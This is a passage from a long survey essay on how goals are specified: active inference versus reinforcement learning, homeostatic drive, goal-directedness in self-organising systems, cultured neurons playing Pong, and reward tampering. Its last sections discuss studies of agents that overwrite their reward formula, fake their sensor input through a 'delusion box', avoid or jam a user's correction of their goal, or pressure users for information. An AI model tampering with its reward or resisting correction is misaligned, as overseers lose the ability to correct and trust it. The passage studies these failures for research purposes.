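*Sophisticated inference*, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, introduced, solves this by searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes. For states the agent can see, its rule is

G(a | s) = D(p(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)) + E[G(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is the action with the lowest G in the next state. Da Costa and colleagues proved that, in the same limit, this recursion gives the reward-maximising policy for any finite number of steps.

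The recursion also has the form of an undiscounted Bellman equation at every temperature. Its cost per step is the divergence D(p(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)), which depends only on the present state and action. A reinforcement learner with minus this divergence as its reward would therefore choose the same actions. When states are hidden, the agent's beliefs take the place of the state, and the reward is minus the sum of the next step's risk and ambiguity.

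The translation is exact, but the resulting reward depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Replacing the fair coin with a biased one would change the reward for tossing it, even though both results are as good as before. A designer who uses prior preferences can leave C unchanged and update only the agent's model. This is convenient, but only if the designer wants the agent to value uncertainty about results.

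### Where the reward enters the model

Control as inference, like active inference, treats reward as a log-probability. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) found that the two methods differ mainly in where they encode reward. Control as inference encodes it in the likelihood of an optimality variable and leaves the agent's model of the world neutral. Active inference has no such variable and encodes reward in the agent's prior over observations, which biases its model of the future towards the observations it prefers.

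Control as inference rewards randomness in the agent's actions, so the agent tries things regardless of what it might learn from them. The objective in active inference includes information gain, which directs the agent towards actions that reduce its uncertainty. Millidge and colleagues also considered a version of active inference that encodes reward in the likelihood of observations. The information gain disappeared, and the objective became identical to that of control as inference in fully observed problems. Describing action as inference therefore does not guarantee directed exploration, which depends on how the designer encodes the goal.

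A model biased towards what the agent wants could also make the agent misjudge the current state of the world. Suppose a device prefers 20 °C, with a variance of 1, and its thermometer reads 16 °C, with an error variance of 1. If it used the preference as its prior belief about the room, it would estimate 18 °C and heat too little. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) suggests keeping an accurate model for perception and prediction and a biased copy for judging plans. The biased copy then serves much the same purpose as a reward function.

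### Does the formula follow from the free-energy principle?

Supporters often present the information gain as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where designers add exploration bonuses by hand. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and should therefore choose the plan with the lowest future free energy, averaged over the observations it might make.

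Millidge and colleagues reply that this average is a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future. The two are related by

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain.

With exact beliefs, the free energy of the future in the sensor example is 1.10 for every plan, so the device has no reason to switch the sensor on. If the preferences enter through the likelihood of observations instead, the free energy of the future equals the expected inaccuracy plus the information gain. Between two equally accurate plans, the agent would prefer the one expected to give it less information. Millidge and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy into the future does not by itself produce curiosity. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) likewise distinguishes the expected value of variational free energy from the standard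 definition of expected free energy.

Friston defended expected free energy in 2019 by arguing that it is an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's own future internal and active states, so lowering it keeps this surprisal down. Millidge and colleagues found that it is usually a lower bound on the expected surprisal of future observations, and lowering a lower bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. For example, the working sensor reduces the expected free energy G from 1.10 to 0.41, while the expected surprisal stays at 1.10. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they bound different quantities. But Friston's result assumes that the system approaches a steady state, and a designer choosing an objective for a robot has no obvious reason to assume this.

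Millidge and colleagues propose minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. This objective keeps the information gain and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so a single quantity covers perception and planning. It also favours unpredictable observations. In the sensor example it equals the risk, which is 0.41 for both the working and the broken sensor, so it does not favour the working sensor over one that gives random readings.

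This weakens the claim that active inference explains curiosity, which has to be added to reinforcement learning. But, as Millidge and colleagues say themselves, it doesn't make expected free energy a bad objective.

### Comparing agents in practice

In 2009 Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel used the problem of driving a weak car up a steep hill to argue that an agent could learn adaptive behaviour without rewards. Da Costa and colleagues report that in later direct comparisons, active inference often, but not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning. They cite Sajid and colleagues (2021) among the studies that found marked improvements in volatile environments.

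An agent that seeks information should do well when its surroundings keep changing, especially compared with one that explores at random. But researchers have regularly proposed information bonuses for reinforcement learners too. To test whether the vocabulary itself makes a difference, an experiment would have to give both agents the same model, planning method and incentive to seek information.

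Nuijten and de Vries came close to this in July 2026 with a small maze. One of two places is the goal, and the agent does not know which. It earns 1 for ending at the goal and −1 for ending at the wrong place, provided that a control knob is at its highest setting. A lower setting makes it likely to fall into a safe place worth 0.33. A cue shows which place is the goal, but visiting it takes a step and then drops the agent somewhere at random, so it has to adapt its later moves. Each of six planners played 100 episodes:

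| Planner | Seeks information | Later actions can adapt | Visited the cue | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic inference | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Inference corrected for luck | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
| Active inference, fixed later actions | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| Active inference, adaptable later actions | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |

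Only the planners with both features did well. Seeking information helped an agent little if it could not plan to act on what it learned, and the ability to adapt did not by itself lead an agent to the cue.

The experiment did not include a reward maximiser that plans over its own beliefs. Such an agent would compare an average reward of 0 for guessing, 0.33 for the safe place and nearly 1 for using the cue, and it would visit the cue for the reward alone. The planner corrected for luck avoided the cue because its formula lets later actions depend on which place is the goal, even if the agent has not visited the cue. It therefore plans as if the agent will know the answer either way. Its 44% result shows the effect of ignoring the value of information, which a good reward maximiser would take into account.

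### Designing preferences is like designing rewards

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the choice of preferences matters. Their agents had to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left to the bottom right without knowing in advance what each action would do. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, and "soft" ones spread it according to distance. "Shaped" preferences set a different target for each step to mark out a route. Ten agents of each type trained for 200 episodes, choosing among 256 four-move plans, six of which reach the goal.

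With hard, shaped preferences, every agent succeeded from episode 8 onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer and still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, the success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. However, the agents without shaped preferences learned more about the grid and found all six routes.

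Torresan and colleagues traced some of the failures to the risk term, which can favour plans the agent knows little about. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight. The risk is 4.61 if the agent is certain to be on a wrong tile, but only 1.91 if it could equally be on any of the nine. A known route to the goal crosses three wrong tiles first, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. An unfamiliar plan that could lead anywhere looks better because its total risk is lower, at 4 × 1.91 = 7.6. If the preference at each step is instead 0.92 for the right tile at that step, the known route's total risk falls to 0.33.

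Torresan and colleagues compare hard and soft preferences to sparse and dense rewards, and conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function. Their soft preferences name a tile for each step, which favours one of six equally good routes. This form of shaping therefore lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The study did not include a reinforcement learner for comparison, so it cannot show that either approach learns faster.

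### Larger problems

Scoring every plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. The grid's four actions give 256 plans of four moves but about a trillion plans of twenty. Da Costa and colleagues call scaling an open problem for active inference, although the number of plans grows just as fast for reinforcement learners that plan with a model.

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, say that earlier attempts to use active inference in machine learning had mostly rediscovered familiar exploration methods, without major practical gains. Their program avoids predicting each future state. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole spread of possible returns, and adds a compressed representation of states and actions. They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks, ranking the programs from best (1) to worst in each run. These are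 the average ranks by final return:

| Tasks | Distributional Active Inference | Same program without the active inference part | Best other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 with simulated bodies | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 controlled from images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The comparison with the second column is useful because the two programs differ only in the part that comes from active inference. That part improved the average rank in all three groups, although ranks do not measure how large the improvements were. It also added about 12% to the computing time.

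The gains are weak evidence about expected free energy, though. Akgül and colleagues state that their program has no explicit expected free energy objective and does not separate the value of information from the value of reaching a goal. Its preferred futures are those with high returns, computed from an ordinary reward function. A simpler test suggests that the advantage comes from the compressed representation. In a grid world where a single hidden dimension determined what happened, the program outperformed both ordinary distributional learning and a learner with an explicit model, and its lead widened as the grid grew. Where there was no such dimension, it did about as well as ordinary distributional learning.

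## Where does the goal come from in a living or self-organising system?

A designer chooses a reinforcement learner's rewards or an active inference agent's prior preferences, but nobody chooses them for an animal. A theory that begins with an animal's rewards, costs or prior beliefs therefore has to explain why the animal has those and not others. The oldest scientific answers start from the body, which works only within narrow limits of temperature, water and blood sugar.

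### Set points and feedback

A *set point* is the value that a regulator pushes a quantity towards, such as 20 °C for the room. In *negative feedback*, the regulator measures the deviation from the set point and acts to reduce it. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used negative feedback to explain purposeful behaviour in animals and machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, credit this line of work with separating goal-directed organisation from conscious intention and an outside designer.

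The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added an account of learning in 1952. An organism survives only if certain essential variables stay within limits. When one of these variables goes outside its limits, Ashby's model system changes its internal connections at random until an arrangement brings the variable back. The system's goal is to keep each variable within a range rather than at a single value, and the arrangement it finds is its policy.

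A simple feedback device has one fixed response to each deviation, but a hungry animal may need a long series of different actions to find food. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn such a series, but not where the reward comes from. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines reinforcement learning with feedback control by calculating the reward from the state of the body.

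### Reward as a fall in drive

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be regulated quantities such as temperature and glucose, and let h\*₁, h\*₂ and so on be their set points. Keramati and Gutkin define the *drive* as a measure of the body's distance from its set points,

D = (Σ |h\*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

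r = D(before) − D(after).

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the squared distance from the set point. If an animal is 4 units short of food and eats 3 units, its drive falls from 16 to 1 and the meal pays 15. Other meals from the same starting point pay as follows:

| Size of meal | Distance from set point afterwards | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 below | 4 | 12 |
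| 3 | 1 below | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 above | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 5 above | 25 | −9 |

Older models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a larger meal was always more rewarding. Here the reward rises and then falls as the meal gets larger, a prediction that experimenters can test.

The curve also makes the animal risk-averse. A guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12, whereas an even chance of 0 or 4 units gives 8 on average. Other needs can also reduce the reward from food. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the same 3 units of food lower the drive only from 22.6 to 16.0, so the reward is 6.6 instead of 15. This fits evidence that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another.

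Keramati and Gutkin start from physiological stability, which researchers can measure without observing the animal's choices. Their account therefore avoids Friston, Adams and Montague's objection that reward-based explanations are circular.

### Why the animal has to discount

Suppose two animals start 4 units below the set point and reach it in two steps. One moves steadily toward it, and the other first drops to 8 units below.

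| Distance from set point | Rewards | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 1, then 0 | 15, 1 | 16 | 15.9 |
| 4, then 8, then 0 | −48, 64 | 16 | 9.6 |

Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and the total is always the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that maximised this total would not care whether it came close to death on the way. With discounting, the total for a path that ends at the set point is

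D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. Since D₀ is fixed, the path with the most discounted reward is also the path with the least discounted deviation. In the terms of potential-based shaping, each reward is a harmless shaping term minus a real cost of (1 − γ) times the new drive. The theory is therefore an exact translation between a reward for improvement and a cost for deviation.

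Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards in order to stay healthy. That follows only if the brain rewards improvement. An animal whose reward at each step was minus its drive would avoid deviations without discounting. The theory also predicts that an animal offered both a gain and an equal loss will take the gain first. From 4 units below, gaining 3 and then losing 3 gives a total reward of 15 − 13.5 = 1.5, while the reverse order gives −33 + 29.7 = −3.3. But a reward of minus the drive favours the same order, so this test cannot show which reward the brain uses.

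### Anticipation and taste

Some bodily responses begin before the disturbance they counteract, which would be impossible for a device that reacts only to present deviations. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

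Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the pattern with simulated agents that could respond to the cue by warming themselves or by doing nothing. The agents learned to warm themselves because this reduced the total deviation over the following day. The simulation, which offered only these two options, shows that the proposed reward is sufficient for such learning, but not that rats calculate it. The theory also predicts that animals can learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. According to Keramati and Gutkin, a rival theory treats anticipation as a reflex and does not predict this.

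In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet the same total amount of water satisfied them by either route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much its drive will fall, learns from that estimate, and stops eating or drinking when its actual need is met. The estimate can be wrong, as when an animal works for saccharin, which has no calories.

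One model of overeating adds a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food. If the model uses the squared distance from the set point and each meal has size K, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For meals of 1 unit, a bonus of 4 is equivalent to raising the set point by 2 units, or to the animal sensing its reserves as 2 units lower than they are. The same overeating could therefore come from a misleading reward, a different goal or a mistaken perception.

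Researchers have since applied the theory to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to nutrition over long periods. The theory does not yet cover rewards that have no known link to a regulated quantity, such as novelty or company. It also does not explain why parents sacrifice themselves for their young, which makes sense only if survival is a means to reproduction.

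### Where set points come from

Natural selection is the obvious source of set points for food and temperature. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, describes selection and many learning algorithms with one equation. The part due to selection is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, θ),

where θ is the trait, w is relative fitness (a type's growth compared with the average) and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.

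Suppose half of a population has a set point of 37 °C and half has one of 39 °C, and the first type leaves three times as many offspring. The relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, the covariance between relative fitness and set point is −0.5, and the average set point falls from 38 °C to 37.5 °C. The covariance equals the variance of the set point (1) times the slope of relative fitness against set point (−0.5). The variance acts like the step size by which a slope-climbing learning algorithm multiplies the slope. Frank treats fitness as a quantity to maximise, so minus fitness is a cost.

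The equation doesn't explain why the cooler animals left more offspring, because relative fitness here is just the growth that took place. Selection also needs variation. If every animal had a set point of 39 °C, the covariance would be zero and selection would not change the set point, even if 37 °C were much better.

Evolved rewards need not resemble fitness. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg distinguished an animal's fitness, measured over its whole life, from the reward that guides its learning during that life. The best reward function is the one that produces the fittest learners, and it may differ from fitness when a learner has limited time and knowledge. An animal that learned only from its number of surviving offspring might starve before its first reward, whereas a sweet taste gives it feedback many times a day. Evolved rewards therefore depart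 from Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the final result, with the drawback that an animal may be drawn to saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

In 2019 Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield asked who designs the reward function of a biological system. They favoured theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the distance between them along several dimensions. Such theories explain how value can change with circumstances, but not where the desired states come from when no bodily need fixes them.

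Keramati and Gutkin connect their theory to surprisal by adding the assumption that evolution has led each species to occupy states with probabilities proportional to exp(−D), where D is drive. Drive and surprisal would then differ only by a constant.

### Goals without an objective function

Other researchers describe goals without assigning a number to each state. An *attractor* is a state or set of states to which a system returns after small disturbances, and its *basin* contains every state from which the system returns to it. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes Francis Heylighen's 2023 proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin. A ball at the bottom of a bowl would be goal-directed by this definition, so Heylighen restricted the idea to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium,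 such as living things.

A mathematician can usually find a function that decreases along every path to a stable attractor and treat that function as a cost. Many functions meet this condition, so the attractor doesn't determine how much worse one deviation is than another. For example, if a room drifts steadily back to 20 °C and x is its deviation from that temperature, then x², |x| and x⁴ all decrease along the way. The householder and her neighbour in the first section could therefore share the same attractor, even though they disagreed about gambles between temperatures.

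The same difficulty arises in research on body weight. Some researchers think weight has no set point and settles where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can write an energy function with its minimum at the settling point and treat it as the drive. This redefines the set point as the value where the system settles, even if its target is different. For Kalman's device in the cold spell, the energy function would have its minimum at 14 °C, where the room settled, not at the device's 20 °C target.

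López-Díaz and Gershenson object that returning to an attractor is too weak a test of goal-directedness, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats do this too, not just cells. They define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards the system's own *viability*, or ability to keep existing. A thermostat's user decides what counts as failure, whereas a cell's standard of failure comes from its own organisation, because the cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it going. They reserve "agency" for systems that also adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

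Viability is easy to state as a utility that is 1 for staying alive and 0 for dying. The value of a state is then the probability of surviving from there, which may fall gradually as reserves shrink. Even a goal that only distinguishes life from death could therefore produce a graded drive and explain why an animal eats long before it is in danger. Calculating this probability would require the probabilities of finding food, falling ill and so on, which a list of viable states does not include.

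Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, use "utility" for a benefit that a system gains from its own organisation, independently of any external reward. They study systems such as flocks and magnets near a critical point, the boundary between order and disorder. In several models, the predictability gained per unit of work is greatest at this point, and they suggest that collective behaviour moves there for this reason. In a flock, natural selection could favour behaviour that brings this benefit. But the standard model of a sandpile reaches a critical state because sand arrives slowly and leaves in avalanches, so a system can end up where some quantity is greatest without pursuing it.

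### Patterns that turn away from blind spots

Cool and colleagues looked for goal-directed behaviour in Lenia, a computer simulation with no rewards and no natural selection. Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's value based on a weighted average of the values around it. Some starting arrangements produce compact patterns that keep their shape as they move across the grid.

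The experimenters marked parts of the grid as blind regions, which the cells left out of their averages. They placed four kinds of pattern in ten environments, started each in 360 directions, and ran every simulation for 2,000 steps. They counted a pattern as dead if it almost vanished, and as recovered if its distribution of cell values returned to the range recorded in undisturbed patterns.

Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blind regions or skirt their edges, while the fourth usually died on contact. Cool and colleagues call the turning "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but their explanation does not involve fear. A disturbed pattern tends to recover its shape, but it can end up with a new heading because the rules of the grid treat all directions alike.

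To test this, they placed a small blind patch at every point on each pattern's body and measured the recovery time, the greatest distortion and the change in heading. A patch on the right side generally turned the pattern left, and vice versa. Large turns occurred only after long recoveries with a lot of distortion, and the patches that caused them were next to points where a patch killed the pattern or prevented recovery. The direction of these turns is also evidence against a possible objection to the first experiment, that the patterns turned at random and only those that happened to turn away survived.

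An observer could describe the patterns as minimising a cost for entering blind regions, and predict many of their paths. The body maps support a simpler description, in which the attractor is a shape and avoidance is a side effect of returning to it. Cool and colleagues point out that the patterns could have turned towards the danger. They cannot yet predict from the rules which patterns will turn away, and they tested only one kind of disturbance. Whether Lenia patterns have a goal also depends on how a goal is defined. The patterns return to an attractor, but a programmer supplied the rule that maintains them, so they would probably fail a test that requires a system to produce the conditions of its own survival.

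### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested a prediction of the free-energy principle on living cells. They grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity. The chip connected the culture to a simplified Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

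Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode showed the ball's height, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle. Activity in some areas of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes gave the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, followed by a pause and a new serve in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that the culture should learn to hit the ball if neurons act to make their input less surprising.

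The experiment compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15, in 101 sessions with mouse cells and 138 with human cells. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. The average number of hits per rally rose only in the cultures that played with feedback, and in the later period these cultures did better than all three controls. The simulated paddle moved the most but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement alone does not explain the result.

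The t statistics for the improvement were 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives gains of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. But the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so treating every session as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The human cultures also started out worse than the empty chips and the simulated paddle, so part of their gain only made up for that deficit. Neither kind of culture reliably kept its improvement from one session to the next.

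A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions:

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular burst | Random pulses, a pause and a new serve | Yes |
| Silent | No burst | Silence and a new serve | No significant change |
| No feedback | No burst | The ball bounces and play continues | No significant change |

In the later period, cultures in the silent condition still did better than those with no feedback. Kagan and colleagues suggest that even with silence, what follows a miss is unpredictable, because the next serve goes in a random direction.

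Much of the criticism concerned the word "sentience". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that the cultures showed intelligent and sentient behaviour. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the work interesting but unsurprising, and described the results as simple circuit responses. The original team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense. Their paper defines it as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feeling. They also accepted that their introduction had left out earlier research the critics cited. None of this settles whether the paddle control improved, which depends on the measurements.

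*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning programs. A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each program also trained for 70. The cultures achieved more hits per rally, whether the programs received an image of the game or only a few numbers for the positions. All three programs overtook the cultures when they trained for tens of thousands of rallies. Many of the same researchers ran the comparison on the same laboratory system, so it is not an independent replication. It also measures how fast the systems learn, which is little evidence of what a culture's goal is.

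### What the Pong experiment can distinguish

The free-energy principle had a practical advantage here because it suggested a kind of feedback to try when nobody knew what would count as a reward for neurons in a dish. But once the result is known, a reward theorist can predict the same improvement by assigning a positive reward to the regular burst and a negative one to the random pulses, and an engineer can predict it by treating the random pulses as a cost.

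The random pulses also had twice the voltage of the regular burst and lasted forty times as long, so the cultures might have learned to avoid strong or prolonged stimulation, whether or not it was predictable. Kagan and colleagues mention another possible mechanism, in which rapid regular firing strengthens the connections in use and random stimulation disrupts them. This could produce learning without the culture representing either a reward or a prediction.

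A simple surprisal account has trouble explaining the silent condition. Silence is easy to predict, much like the dark room that critics of the free-energy principle describe, so a culture that acted only to make its input predictable might have learned to miss. The account could appeal to the random serve after the silence, but then its prediction depends on how much several seconds of silence count against one uncertain serve. Kagan and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the neurons' activity as a rough measure of surprise. It rose after random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even higher after silence, which produced less learning. They describe their evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

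A clearer test would be to follow every miss with pulses that are as strong and prolonged as the random ones but perfectly regular. The culture's performance should improve less than with random pulses if it learns to avoid surprise, but just as much if it learns to avoid strong stimulation. Either result would help explain where the culture's goal comes from, although a theorist could still write that goal as a reward, a cost or a set of prior preferences.

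## Is the goal a signal the system receives or an outcome it evaluates?

In earlier examples, −x² served as both a reward and a utility, where x is the room's deviation from 20 °C. But the learning program in the device receives only a number that a circuit computes from a thermometer reading, and this number equals −x² only while the thermometer is accurate. The householder's utility depends on the room's actual temperature, whatever the thermometer reads.

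Suppose the room is at 18 °C. The device can heat the room to 20 °C, which uses energy worth 1, or warm only its own thermometer, which uses energy worth 0.01. It can also, using no energy, replace the circuit's formula with one that always returns 100.

| Action | Room | Reading | Reward received, less energy | Utility of the room, less energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18 °C | 18 °C | −4 | −4 |
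| Heat the room | 20 °C | 20 °C | −1 | −1 |
| Warm the thermometer | 18 °C | 20 °C | −0.01 | −4.01 |
| Overwrite the formula | 18 °C | 18 °C | 100 | −4 |

A device that maximises the reward it receives will overwrite the formula, or warm the thermometer if it cannot reach the formula. If energy were free, warming the thermometer and heating the room would give it the same reward. A device that evaluates the room's predicted temperature will heat the room. The two devices behave alike only if neither can tamper with the thermometer or the formula, as Sutton and Barto assume when they place the reward outside the agent.

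In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call overwriting the formula *reward function tampering* and warming the thermometer *input tampering*. They distinguish both from exploiting a badly chosen reward. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game, but it does not interfere with the reward process. Tampering is also called "wireheading", after a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres, and did it so often that they forgot to eat.

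An engineer who writes a cost has to make the same choice between the room and the reading. Let u be the number of degrees by which the device warms the room, and w the number by which it warms the thermometer separately. If the cost is on the reading, the device minimises

(2 − u − w)² + u² + 0.01w².

The solution is to warm the room by 0.02 degrees and the thermometer by 1.96. If the first term is (2 − u)² instead, the device warms the room by 1 degree and does not warm the thermometer.

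### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) described the *delusion box*, a general device for tampering with an agent's inputs. It sits between the environment and the agent and changes the agent's observations according to a program the agent writes. They asked which of four idealised learning agents would use it.

A reinforcement learning agent would program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box being real and expects an average reward of r̄ without it. Its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most Pr̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 83% if r̄ is 0.8.

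A goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 for reaching its goal, but it would use the box too. It recognises success from its observations, so it can program the box to show the shortest sequence that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent would program the box to show an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

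A utility function therefore offers no protection if it depends only on observations. Prior preferences over thermometer readings have the same weakness, but an active inference agent also values information, which gives it some reason to keep the thermometer accurate.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simple case, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once it has the maximum reward, only a change to its code can reduce that reward. It can still watch for danger, because the box can change the reward without changing the rest of the observation. A goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, which would stop it from seeing danger, so it might first try to make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. These conclusions rest on informal arguments about ideal agents that no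 computer could run exactly.

### Evaluating a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. For the room, the model needs separate variables for the temperatures of the room and the thermometer, and a rule that the thermometer follows the room unless something else is warming it. With this model, a reading of 20 °C is no evidence of a warm room if the device has just warmed the thermometer.

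In Hibbard's main example, three on–off variables cycle through seven patterns, with a 1% chance of an error at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but it would then lose track of the cycle after an error and score less. An agent of this kind usually avoids tampering with its observations because better information lets it choose better actions. In a perfectly predictable environment, that reason disappears once the agent has learned the model, because it no longer needs to observe anything. Hibbard gave examples but did not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

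A utility function over states of the world can still favour tampering if it refers to the wrong part of the model, because the reward signal is itself part of the world. According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state behind its observations. But if its utility equals the reward as altered by any delusion, the agent gets the most utility from a delusion that fixes the reward at its maximum.

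A designer cannot name the right variable in the agent's model, because the agent has not yet learned it. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having it find the matching part of the model. The description may match nothing or the wrong thing. For example, if the room and the thermometer never differed during learning, the model might have a single variable for both, and warming the thermometer could then increase a utility defined on that variable.

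The model can also be wrong about the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Even an accurate model can cause trouble if the formula doesn't match the way the model stores information. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might store a 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models but kept the same formula, the formula would encourage the opposite behaviour.

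### Judging the future by the present goal

A world model does not by itself stop an agent from overwriting its formula. That depends on which formula the agent uses to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues compare two objectives for an agent choosing at time k:

Σ R(sₜ; θₜ) and Σ R(sₜ; θₖ),

where θₜ is the formula in force at the later time t and θₖ is the present one. Under the first objective, overwriting the formula earns 100 at every step. Under the second, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, the room is still at 18 °C and scores −4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 result along these lines, that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

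However, such an agent may resist legitimate changes to its goal. Suppose the householder plans to lower the target to 17 °C tomorrow. The present formula scores every hour at 17 °C as −9, so a device that foresees the change has a reason to jam the controls. One remedy is to make the device plan as if its present formula will govern all its later actions. It then expects to gain nothing by preventing the change.

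Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial formula rewards rocks. The user corrects the formula if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it.

| Agent | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Changes the formula to reward both, and collects both |
| Uses the present formula and foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
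| Uses the present formula and ignores changes | Lets the user correct the formula and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores changes to its formula has no reason to protect the formula from accidents. An agent that learns from the user avoids this problem, but it may value information so highly that it forces the user to answer questions. The results also assume that the formula affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the formula, the agent might change the formula to convince them that it will cooperate.

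Using the present formula does not prevent input tampering, because a formula that takes the thermometer reading as its input still rewards warming the thermometer. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine this approach with rewards computed from the agent's beliefs. The designer still has to choose a good reward.

### When rewards and utilities are equivalent

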